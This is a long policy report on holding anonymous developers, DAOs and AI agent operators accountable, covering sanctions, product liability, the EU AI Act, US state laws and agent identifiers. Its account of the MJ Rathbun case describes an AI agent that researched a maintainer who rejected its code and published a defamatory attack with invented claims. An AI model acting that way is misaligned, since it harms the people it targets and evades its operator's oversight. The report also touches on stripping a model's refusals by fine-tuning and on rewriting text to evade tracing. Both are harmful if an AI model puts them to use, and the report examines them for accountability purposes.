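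### Whether a government can sanction code

A government can put a website or a cryptocurrency address on a sanctions list without first suing its owner. In August 2022, the US Treasury did this to Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where cryptocurrency came from.

A Tornado Cash user might pay 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a shared pool and receive a password, then later use it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If thousands of people use the same pool, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money. It also had honest users, including a man who donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment to him.

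The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum network that run automatically when someone sends them a request. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed their control over at least 20 contracts. After that, nobody could alter those contracts or switch them off.

Six users challenged the sanctions, which rested mainly on a law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property has to be something a person can own and that owners can normally keep other people out, but nobody could keep anyone out of the pools.

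The Treasury argued that its rules counted contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties and these programs had nobody on the other side, and that the programs were tools for providing a service. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The sanctions hadn't stopped the pools from working, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Willett accepted that leaving such technology outside the sanctions law had real downsides but said that only Congress could change the law.

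The Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and described this as an exercise of its discretion (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). It then told the trial court that there was nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). The judge disagreed and ruled in April that the listing had been unlawful.

The ruling doesn't protect all code. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, many groups behind similar networks keep some control over them, and the court's reasoning would probably not apply to those networks.

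### Prosecuting the people who wrote it

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, continued after the decision about Tornado Cash's code. Prosecutors accused him of helping to launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

Prosecutors want to retry Storm on those two charges, which carry a combined maximum of 40 years in prison. The judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, but the judge had not ruled on the request as of late August 2026. His lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music using its service.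 Whatever happens at the retrial, Storm faces up to five years in prison on his existing conviction unless the judge overturns it, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralised finance.

Storm worked under his own name, so prosecutors didn't have to identify him. They did have to identify the operator of Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, because he used a pseudonym. The service ran for about ten years before police arrested Roman Sterlingov in 2021. He denied being the operator, but a jury convicted him. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Investigators can therefore identify the person behind a pseudonym years later, especially if that person left a trail of payments.

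US criminal law has no equivalent of a default judgment. Prosecutors can sometimes charge a person they can describe but not name, which can keep the time limit for bringing charges from running out. But the trial can't begin unless the defendant is in the courtroom.

### Suing a group with no leader

Some projects have no single owner to sue because a large group controls them. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members make decisions by voting with digital tokens, often without knowing one another's names. The case against Ooki DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, tested whether a regulator could sue such a group.

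A company called bZeroX ran the platform until August 2021, when it handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, alleged that the founders hoped the change would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022, the company and its founders paid $250,000 to settle the case against them, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

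The DAO had no office or official representative. Judge William Orrick let the CFTC deliver the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum. Four cryptocurrency investors and advocacy groups objected. One of them, the DeFi Education Fund, argued that the CFTC had not shown that these methods would reach the members who had voted. Orrick later learned that the CFTC already knew who two American members were, and he ordered it to serve them as well.

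Judge Orrick upheld the notice in December 2022. The forum existed to discuss the DAO's business, and members had started talking about the lawsuit there soon after the notice appeared. Because the CFTC was suing the group, it didn't have to notify every member.

He also rejected the idea that the CFTC was suing a piece of technology. Like bZeroX before them, the members held administrative keys that let them change the trading software. That control made the DAO very different from Tornado Cash's pools, which no longer had keys that could change them.

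The DAO never appeared in court, and Judge Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. He found that the DAO was an association, and therefore a "person" under the law that the CFTC enforces. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading. He also ordered the DAO, and any firm that hosted its website or registered its domain, to take the site down. The judgment is a useful but limited precedent. Outside groups filed arguments, but no defendant contested the CFTC's account of the facts.

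### What carries over to AI models

| Lesson from the crypto cases | Would it apply to an AI model? |
|---|---|
| A court can accept notice through a project's own forum | Yes, if the developer still reads it, for example a chat server or the discussion page for the model |
| A court can treat a group as one defendant | Probably, if its members jointly control a service or account |
| Sanctions law does not cover code that nobody can own | Only in part, because people own the computers and services that run a model |
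| A regulator can penalise an unregistered trading platform | No, because this depends on financial law |
| Prosecutors can charge people for transmitting money illegally | No, unless the model's operator also handles other people's money |

The lesson about sanctions is the hardest to apply to AI. A hosted model is much like an ordinary business, because somebody controls the servers and can switch them off. Published weights are more like Tornado Cash's pools, since the developer can't recall them. But unlike a smart contract, which keeps running by itself on a shared network, weights do nothing until an operator loads them onto a computer. A government could therefore sanction a foreign operator even if it couldn't sanction the weights.

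The file might also be property. Willett distinguished the pools from copyrights, which people can own. Many developers claim rights over their weights through a licence, but US courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights that a computer produced during training. The same sanctions law stops the president from blocking the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that published weights qualify.

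The sanctions law also requires a foreign interest in the property, which the Treasury may be unable to show if nobody knows where the developer lives. It had less trouble sanctioning LockBit's leader, because investigators had already identified him as a Russian.

The Ooki case depended even more on the laws that govern trading platforms. Platforms of that type have to register and check their customers' identities, so the CFTC could sue without finding anyone who had lost money. The United States has no general duty to register AI models, and an injured person would have to prove what the model did and why its developer was at fault. The law behind the Ooki case also let the court count the DAO's activity anywhere in the country toward jurisdiction. A person who sues under state law usually has to connect the developer to that state, which is difficult if all the developer did was upload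 a file.

### Whether such cases deter anyone

On an optimistic view, a lawsuit can be worth bringing even if the plaintiff never collects any money. San Francisco's case revealed names and persuaded some registrars to help, and Microsoft's led members of Storm-2139 to turn on one another. Legal pursuit also makes operating harder, because operators have to replace domains and worry about being identified. Bitcoin Fog's operator was imprisoned after a decade, which might worry developers who expect a pseudonym to protect them permanently.

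The pessimistic view is that the law mostly catches people who were careless or never hid. Storm used his own name. Briver was a company that could be served and had a reason to settle. ClothOff's alleged operators are in Belarus. An anonymous developer who takes no payments and uploads a file once would leave much less evidence than any of them. Doe suits in which the plaintiff never identifies the defendant also get little attention, so the well-known cases make such suits look more likely to succeed than they are.

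Prosecuting named developers could encourage anonymity. A programmer who follows Storm's case may decide to publish a privacy tool under a false name, whether or not the tool is legal.

The evidence on deterrence is thin. Traffic to leading nudify sites rose slightly during 2025, while San Francisco's case was under way. Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent. Legal action probably does little to deter careful developers who publish weights for free. It is more likely to work against a service that needs customers, because the service has to stay easy to find and keep a way to take money.

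Chiu told Mantzarlis that more people needed to take responsibility, including the technology companies that help these services operate. His office took that approach in July 2026 when it sent letters to Apple and Google, which both have offices in California and enough money to pay any judgment.

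## Making other parties answerable

If nobody can find a model's developer, the law can sometimes make another party answer for the harm. Some laws name a substitute who must compensate the injured person, and others make it a crime to supply or possess a harmful tool. Both kinds of law work best when a company has sold something and worst when a developer has given a model away.

### Who pays when the maker is missing

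The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) has an unusually detailed list of parties that can be held liable in a developer's place. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law. It can make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company wasn't careless. Article 4 counts software as a product. The directive's recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret it, add that this includes AI systems people use over the internet.

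Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Financial losses and invasions of privacy don't count on their own. Article 8 then sets out who is liable:

| Party | When it is liable | What this could mean for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, Article 8(1)(a) | Whenever its product is defective and causes harm | The developer, or a company that sells the model under its own brand |
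| Maker of a component, Article 8(1)(b) | When another company builds in the component and it makes the product defective | The developer of a model inside someone else's product |
| Importer, Article 8(1)(c) | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | A European company that brings a foreign AI product to market |
| Authorised representative, Article 8(1)(c) | When a manufacturer outside the EU has appointed one in writing | Rare, because a developer in hiding has no reason to appoint one |
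| Fulfilment service, Article 8(1)(c) | When the EU has no importer or representative for the product | A warehouse that packs and posts devices, but not a download site |
| Distributor, Article 8(3) | When nobody can identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | A shop that sells the device or program |
| Online platform, Article 8(4) | As for a distributor, if an average consumer would think the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product | Some app stores and marketplaces |

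The distributor rule deals with missing makers. A shop can escape liability by naming its supplier, and the injured person can then ask the supplier to do the same. The requests continue until a company either identifies a liable party or has to pay. Shops therefore have a good reason to record where their products came from.

### A customer injured by an unnamed model

Suppose an unnamed hobbyist publishes a model's weights for free. A Dutch company builds the model into a heating controller, which it sells for €300 in January 2027. The model later misreads a sensor and overheats the water, which seriously burns a customer.

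The customer can claim from the Dutch company without knowing who developed the model. The company manufactured the controller, and Article 8(1) makes it liable for a faulty component that it built in. Recital 15 confirms that this applies even if the component was free software from someone who wasn't running a business.

Article 10 normally requires the customer to prove that the controller was defective and caused her burns. But a court presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and scalding water probably qualifies. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, without having to explain how the model works.

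Article 15 bars the company from using its terms of sale to avoid compensating the injured person. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Article 9 covers only evidence the company has, so the company doesn't breach it by lacking the hobbyist's training records, but it may struggle to defend itself without them.

If the customer wins €60,000, the award equals the company's revenue from 200 controllers. Article 14 lets a company that has paid seek a contribution from others who are liable. But the hobbyist isn't liable under the directive, and nobody knows who they are anyway, so the Dutch company bears the whole loss.

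The time limit is also more generous to the customer than in most of the American Doe lawsuits described earlier. Under Article 16, she has three years to sue, starting only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a party she can hold liable. Under Article 17, her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### The same model used at home

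If the customer downloaded the model herself for free and connected it to her boiler, her claim over the model would fail because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The parties who could stand in for the developer are missing too. Under Recital 14, putting such software on an open repository doesn't make it available on the market unless this happens as part of a commercial activity. Nobody imported the model or sold it to her. Nor was there a fulfilment service, which would have to do at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching a product. She might still have a claim against the boiler's manufacturer over the boiler itself, if a safe boiler should have refused such a dangerous setting.

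A model isn't exempt just because it is free to use. A developer acts commercially if it takes personal data in exchange for the software and uses the data for more than improving security or compatibility. Ox Alpha was free, but its weights weren't public during the six days Z.ai stayed anonymous, so the open-source exclusion wouldn't have protected the company then.

Published weights can be harder to classify. A company might give away a model to attract customers to its paid service, and a court could reasonably call that commercial. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, but many developers publish weights without the training code or data, so courts will have to decide whether such a release qualifies as open source.

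### Compensation when nobody is liable

Article 8(5) allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably not funded from public revenue, for people who can't recover money because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. No member state has to create such a scheme, so the article gives the customer with the downloaded model no right to payment.

Compensation for hit-and-run accidents offers a working model. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by drivers who can't be traced, using a levy on motor insurers, who pass the cost on to their customers. Drivers must have insurance, so a large group already exists to share the cost.

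AI developers and users have no equivalent compulsory insurance. A government could instead fund compensation by charging cloud providers or companies that sell AI services. If a scheme paid 500 people a year an average of €20,000 each, it would need €10 million a year plus running costs, or about €1 from each of ten million paying subscribers. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many claims there would be.

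The scheme would also attract false claims. Someone could break their own equipment and blame an anonymous model they had deleted. Administrators could require saved files and logs, or cover only serious injuries. That would control the cost but leave out people who had lost their evidence.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that providers have duties wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for the model.

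The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* says providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there. Regulators can deal with the representative instead of the provider. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* adds that a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the EU AI Act must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why.

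Under the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documents, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. This exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the model's weights, design and instructions for use. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

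A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Ox Alpha uses 18 billion parameters for each token. If Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴. That is well above the 10²³ that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, but below the systemic-risk threshold.

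On that assumption, the published version probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, but the anonymous version could not have, because its weights weren't yet public. Z.ai would so have needed a representative in the EU to offer the anonymous version there, even while the public didn't know who had made it.

### When changing a model makes someone a provider

People who fine-tune a model may also become providers, but only for the changes they make. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, say the Act could be read to cover even slight fine-tuning, but they prefer a reading that covers only changes that significantly alter the model's risks, such as removing its safeguards.

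The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead suggest measuring computation. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the changes take more than a third of the calculations used to train the original. For Ox Alpha, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations on the same assumptions. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens might be enough to remove its refusals, and would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations, a millionth of the threshold.

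A person could therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under the computing test. The product liability directive handles this case better. Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is liable as its manufacturer, and a change can be substantial because it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The directive applies only to commercial supply, so a hobbyist who gives the altered model away is not covered.

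### What the Commission can do without a name

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

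The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. But Article 89 of the EU AI Act requires each complaint to include the provider's contact point, which a company using an anonymously released model may not have.

| Part of the AI Act | Does it work if nobody can name the provider? |
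|---|---|
| Documents and training summary, Article 53 | No, although regulators can see that a public summary is missing |
| Representative in the EU, Article 54 | Only if the provider appointed one before disappearing |
| Complaint from a company using the model, Article 89 | Not without a contact point, which could be an email address under a pseudonym |
| Commission's evaluation, Article 92 | Partly, because it can test a public model but can't get the training records |
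| Restriction or recall, Article 93 | Only if the provider reads the request and chooses to obey |
| Fine, Article 101 | No, because the Commission can't collect it |

Evaluation is the most useful of these powers against an unidentified provider. The Commission could pass its findings to model hosts, but the Act doesn't make hosts responsible in the provider's place. Article 2(5) leaves the EU's existing protections for intermediaries unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Hosts generally aren't liable for a user's illegal file unless they know about it and fail to act quickly.

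The Commission's guidelines do provide a substitute in one situation. If a developer clearly forbids use of its model in the EU and a company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. Oddly, an anonymous developer who forbids EU use therefore passes the duties to a company that regulators can find. Without that ban, the duties stay with the developer and nobody can enforce them.

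### How California and New York define a developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every frontier developer must publish a way to contact it when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

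New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing. After negotiations with the governor, the state replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A developer's spending is a better guide than its revenue to whether it can build a powerful model, but revenue better indicates whether it can afford the paperwork. Both are hard to check when nobody knows which company to examine. An official who suspected that these laws covered an anonymous model would need its training records and its developer's accounts, and the developer could withhold both by staying hidden.

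The laws also miss most of the people likely to remain anonymous. By the rule of thumb above, a model of Ox Alpha's size would need about 930 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Someone who removes the safeguards from a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer under SB 53, which counts the computing power that person used. An earlier California bill would have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Hacker and colleagues point out that such a spending test gives certainty but misses cheap changes that greatly increase a model's risk.

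Neither law makes a host or user take on a missing developer's duties, or gives an injured person a new right to damages. Both laws are useful for supervising companies that already expect to deal with regulators.

### Banning the harmful tool

A government can avoid having to find the original developer by making it a crime to handle the tool. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does this for nudify tools. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a program or service for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

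Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the test is whether a reasonable person would think that someone made or supplied the tool for creating images without consent. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what the supplier privately intended. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool this way. The offence can also cover British people and companies acting abroad.

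Each person who uploads a copy can therefore commit a separate offence, even if nobody identifies the maker. The ban is much less useful against a general image model, because a reasonable person might think the model had many ordinary uses.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further for tools that make child sexual abuse images by also prohibiting possession. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence had not taken effect as of July 2026. People have a defence if they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was. Once the offence is in force, police who find such a model on a suspect's computer won't need to find out who trained it.

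Hosts are exempt from both offences if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they found out. Police investigators and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have defences for their work. An independent safety tester would probably have to rely on the defence for preventing or investigating crime, and so has good reason to contact the police before keeping a suspected model.

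The EU has amended the AI Act to ban similar systems. The amending law of 8 July 2026 entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, nobody may supply or use an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. But the Act's duties for users don't cover purely personal activity, so any case against a teenager who makes such an image at home would have to rely on other laws.

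The ban could also help someone who has suffered medically recognised psychological harm to sue for compensation. Under Article 7 of the product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires. A court would still have to accept that the ban is a safety requirement of this kind.

### Why governments could regulate Bitcoin without its founder

Governments have regulated Bitcoin through the businesses that exchange it rather than through its creator. In March 2013, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, decided that businesses that exchanged Bitcoin for customers had to register, but people who only used it did not. The exchanges also had to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. In 2019, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, told countries to make exchanges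 pass customers' details to one another when they transfer money.

The approach worked because most Bitcoin holders eventually want to change their coins into ordinary money. They usually do so through an exchange, which needs a bank account and has a business to lose. An exchange can fund identity checks from its fees and use Bitcoin's public transaction record to investigate where a customer's coins came from. Binance, the world's largest exchange, had long avoided saying where its headquarters were, but in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

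These rules helped investigators find people who moved criminal money, but they didn't make Bitcoin's founder responsible or compensate people for faults in its design. People can also avoid exchanges by trading directly with one another.

A free model download has no equivalent point of exchange. Someone who downloads a model can use it immediately, without ever having to return to the host or convert the file into anything else. The host may earn nothing from the download, and no public record shows where later copies go.

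Computing power is the closest substitute. As published, Ox Alpha's weights take up about 640 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent computers to run them at full precision. Tse and colleagues conclude that this concentrates the risk from modified frontier models among well-resourced users. A government could impose duties on the companies that rent out those computers. But a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up only about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Cloud companies also don't necessarily know which models their customers run.

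Governments can exert control more easily when an operator charges for access. A nudify service, for example, has to collect money from its customers, so governments can act through the firms that process card payments or convert them to cryptocurrency, much as they can through a Bitcoin exchange.

### Whether it is fair to make others pay

Hacker and colleagues argue that countries often can't enforce their rules against foreign developers, but can enforce them against the local businesses that use those developers' models. A local business has an address, employees and assets. It also chose the model and earns money from the product, whereas a customer harmed by it may not know that the product contains AI.

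Liability changes that choice. Suppose the Dutch company could use a model from a known developer for €4 per controller, or €40,000 for 10,000 controllers. The anonymous model is free but causes two extra injuries costing €60,000 each. If the company isn't liable for injuries, it saves €40,000 by using the anonymous model, while its customers lose €120,000. If it is liable, the known model is cheaper.

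The usual objection is that the company may have had no way to discover the fault. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that a small business selling to the public may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in the systems it uses. Brown recommends that suppliers pass information down the chain and that customers be able to report problems back up. If the developer at the top is anonymous, customers may receive no information and have nowhere to report problems. Even a careful company's tests could also miss a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour.

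Article 11 of the product liability directive gives companies a defence if the best scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company can't use it merely because its own staff didn't know about the defect. If the defence succeeds, the injured person goes without compensation. Article 18 lets member states remove the defence for some products when this serves the public interest.

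Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a widely used open model can spread to everything built on it. If 100 small companies used the same faulty model, many could face claims at the same time and run out of money. Making them liable would not guarantee that their customers got paid, so insurance or a compensation scheme would still matter.

The case for liability is strongest against a business that deliberately builds an unidentified developer's model into a product. The business can test the model, pay for a better-documented alternative or buy insurance, and its insurer has good reason to charge more if nobody knows who made the model. The case is much weaker against a host that stores millions of files and hasn't chosen or checked any particular one. Strict liability would encourage the host to delete harmless work by anyone it couldn't identify, so a duty to act once it knows of a serious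 problem is fairer.

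## Agents with no known operator and systems with no single maker

When a company builds an unidentified developer's model into a product, an injured customer can at least sue the company. But an AI agent can cause harm when no company sold it and nobody can identify the person operating it.

An agent can keep working for days without hearing from its operator, whereas a model only responds when prompted. An agent can have its own email address and website accounts. It can also switch between different companies' models from one request to the next, so losing access to one model doesn't necessarily stop it. The companies that trained the models may be famous and still know very little about what the agent is doing, so the operator is usually the person to find.

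### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month, as a volunteer. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change to speed up some of the project's code. The task was labeled "Good first issue", which maintainers use for jobs suited to beginners (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib required each contribution to have a human who understood it, and because he had written up this task to help new programmers learn.

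The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but kept offering code to other projects.

The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its article because it included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him.

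Nobody claimed the agent until six days after the attack, when its operator came forward without giving a name.

### What the logs show and what the operator says

Shambaugh used GitHub's record of the account's public activity to chart when the agent was active. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and the attack came about eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. A person could hardly have worked so steadily for so long, so the pattern is good evidence that software did the work, although timing can be faked. The record can't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because a private message to the agent wouldn't appear on GitHub.

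Everything else about the set-up comes from the operator, whose statement Shambaugh published in part. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator claimed that most of their messages to it were five to ten words long, and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

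The operator posted this statement on the agent's own blog. That is strong evidence that the writer controlled the blog, but it doesn't show that the story is true.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to harass anyone. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

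Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. Which of these happened would matter in court, because deliberately ordering a defamatory post is worse than failing to supervise a program.

The six days after the attack are easier to judge. By the operator's account, the agent reported the negative reaction, and the operator replied only that it should "act more professional". From then on, the operator was choosing to leave the agent running, whoever had started the attack.

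### Who could have stopped the agent

| Party | Could it have stopped the agent? | Could it have identified the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | On GitHub, by suspending the account | Perhaps, from an email address and login records |
| Each model provider | Only until the operator switched to another | Perhaps, from account and payment details |
| Server company, if there was one | Yes, by switching off the virtual machine | Perhaps, from billing details |
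| OpenClaw's developers | No, because the program ran on a machine they didn't control | No |
| The operator | Yes, at any time | Yes, by coming forward |

GitHub was the only company in the table that outsiders could have named at the time. It allows bot accounts, but its terms, in a version that took effect two months after the attack, require a human to register each one and make that person responsible for what it does. A free account requires only a valid email address, not a real name, so GitHub could have acted against the account quickly without knowing whose it was. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent on GitHub and kept the evidence.

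The server company's responsibility is harder to assess because there may not have been a server company. A virtual machine can run on a rented server or a home computer, and the operator did not say which. If the operator rented a server, the company could have switched it off in minutes, but outsiders did not know which company to ask.

Each model provider had records of its part of the agent's work but no easy way of knowing that one of its many customers was behind an argument on GitHub.

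### Matching an agent to a customer's account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link an agent to the account behind it. An investigator puts a unique code, such as an invented reference number, somewhere the agent will read it and notes the time. The investigator then asks model providers to search the prompts they received around that time. The provider that finds the code can look up the account that sent it.

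Shambaugh could have hidden such a code in a reply to MJ Rathbun if providers had offered this kind of search. Using several providers would not have protected the operator, since whichever one processed the reply would have received the code. But the method fails if the agent uses an open-weight model running on its operator's own computer. A successful match also identifies only an account, which could be in a false name.

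If the operator isn't trying to hide, the search is simple. In tests, it found every code that reached the model. An operator who expects such a search can have software reword all incoming text, which destroys the code.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals carried by meaning, such as a caller's mood or way of talking. For conversations, they drew five signals at random from a list of 30, and the provider looked for conversations containing at least three of the five. This method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 other conversations were under way, the provider would have to rule out about 150 of them. A stricter version, which required six of nine signals, found 79% of the marked conversations and would wrongly flag about 20 of the 10,000.

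An operator who knew the full list of signals and rewrote every one cut the first version's success from 96.4% to 19.2%. But in a related test, heavy rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and an agent running a scam or a break-in needs those details.

This kind of search could also expose a dissident's agent to a hostile government. Chocron and colleagues propose that only authorised bodies be allowed to request a search, that the provider run it internally, and that each request be logged so that others can audit it.

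### Proposals for agent identifiers

An investigator wouldn't have to lay a trap if agents carried something like a car's number plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of this idea. Its identifier covers one "instance" of a system, roughly one user's session with a chatbot. The identifier links to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or that it created. If an agent starts 50 others to make scam calls, police who catch one could trace it back to the first.

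The company running the system would issue the identifier. Websites would not normally see the user's name, but the company could give it to the authorities when the law required it.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a later design from a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. An agent's operator registers it with an independent registry, which links the agent to a legally responsible person or company (its "principal") and issues a pseudonymous identifier. A website can check that the identifier exists without learning who the principal is. For a riskier action, such as a large payment, the website can ask for more of the agent's profile, which lists the models it uses, the tests those models have undergone, and what the principal has authorised. A neutral party could hold the principal's name and release it through a legal process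 if the agent caused harm.

Agents are harder to register than cars because they can split, merge and copy themselves. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes a "thin" identity, which connects an agent's actions to a human or company, from a "thick" one, which tells the agent apart from other agents. Someone seeking compensation mostly needs the thin identity.

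Legal scholars have suggested making registration official. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Kevin Werbach proposes a tiered register modelled on company law, in which the basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier. The EU already requires some high-risk AI systems to be registered, but *Law at the Speed of AI* says that most agents probably fall outside that rule.

### What is in use

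The identifiers in use are much simpler. Some companies publish the name their agents give to websites and the internet addresses the agents use. Companies published both for only 7 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). One of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, also signed each request with a private key, so websites could check where the request came from. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to standardise such signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, began work on agent identity in early 2026. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues still described these efforts as early-stage.

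ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum network, sets up a register that gives each agent a public number controlled by a cryptocurrency wallet. The number can help an agent build a reputation, but people can register an agent without giving their names.

| System | What the record holds | Who issues it | Who can look up the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' proposal | Description of the system, past incidents and related agents | The company running the system | That company, and authorities with a legal right to ask |
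| Hadfield and colleagues' proposal | Principal, models, test results and limits of authority | An independent registry | The registry, or a neutral party after a legal process |
| Signed web requests | The company's public key | The company running the agent | That company |
| ERC-8004 | A number, a wallet and a description | Software on a public blockchain | Possibly nobody |

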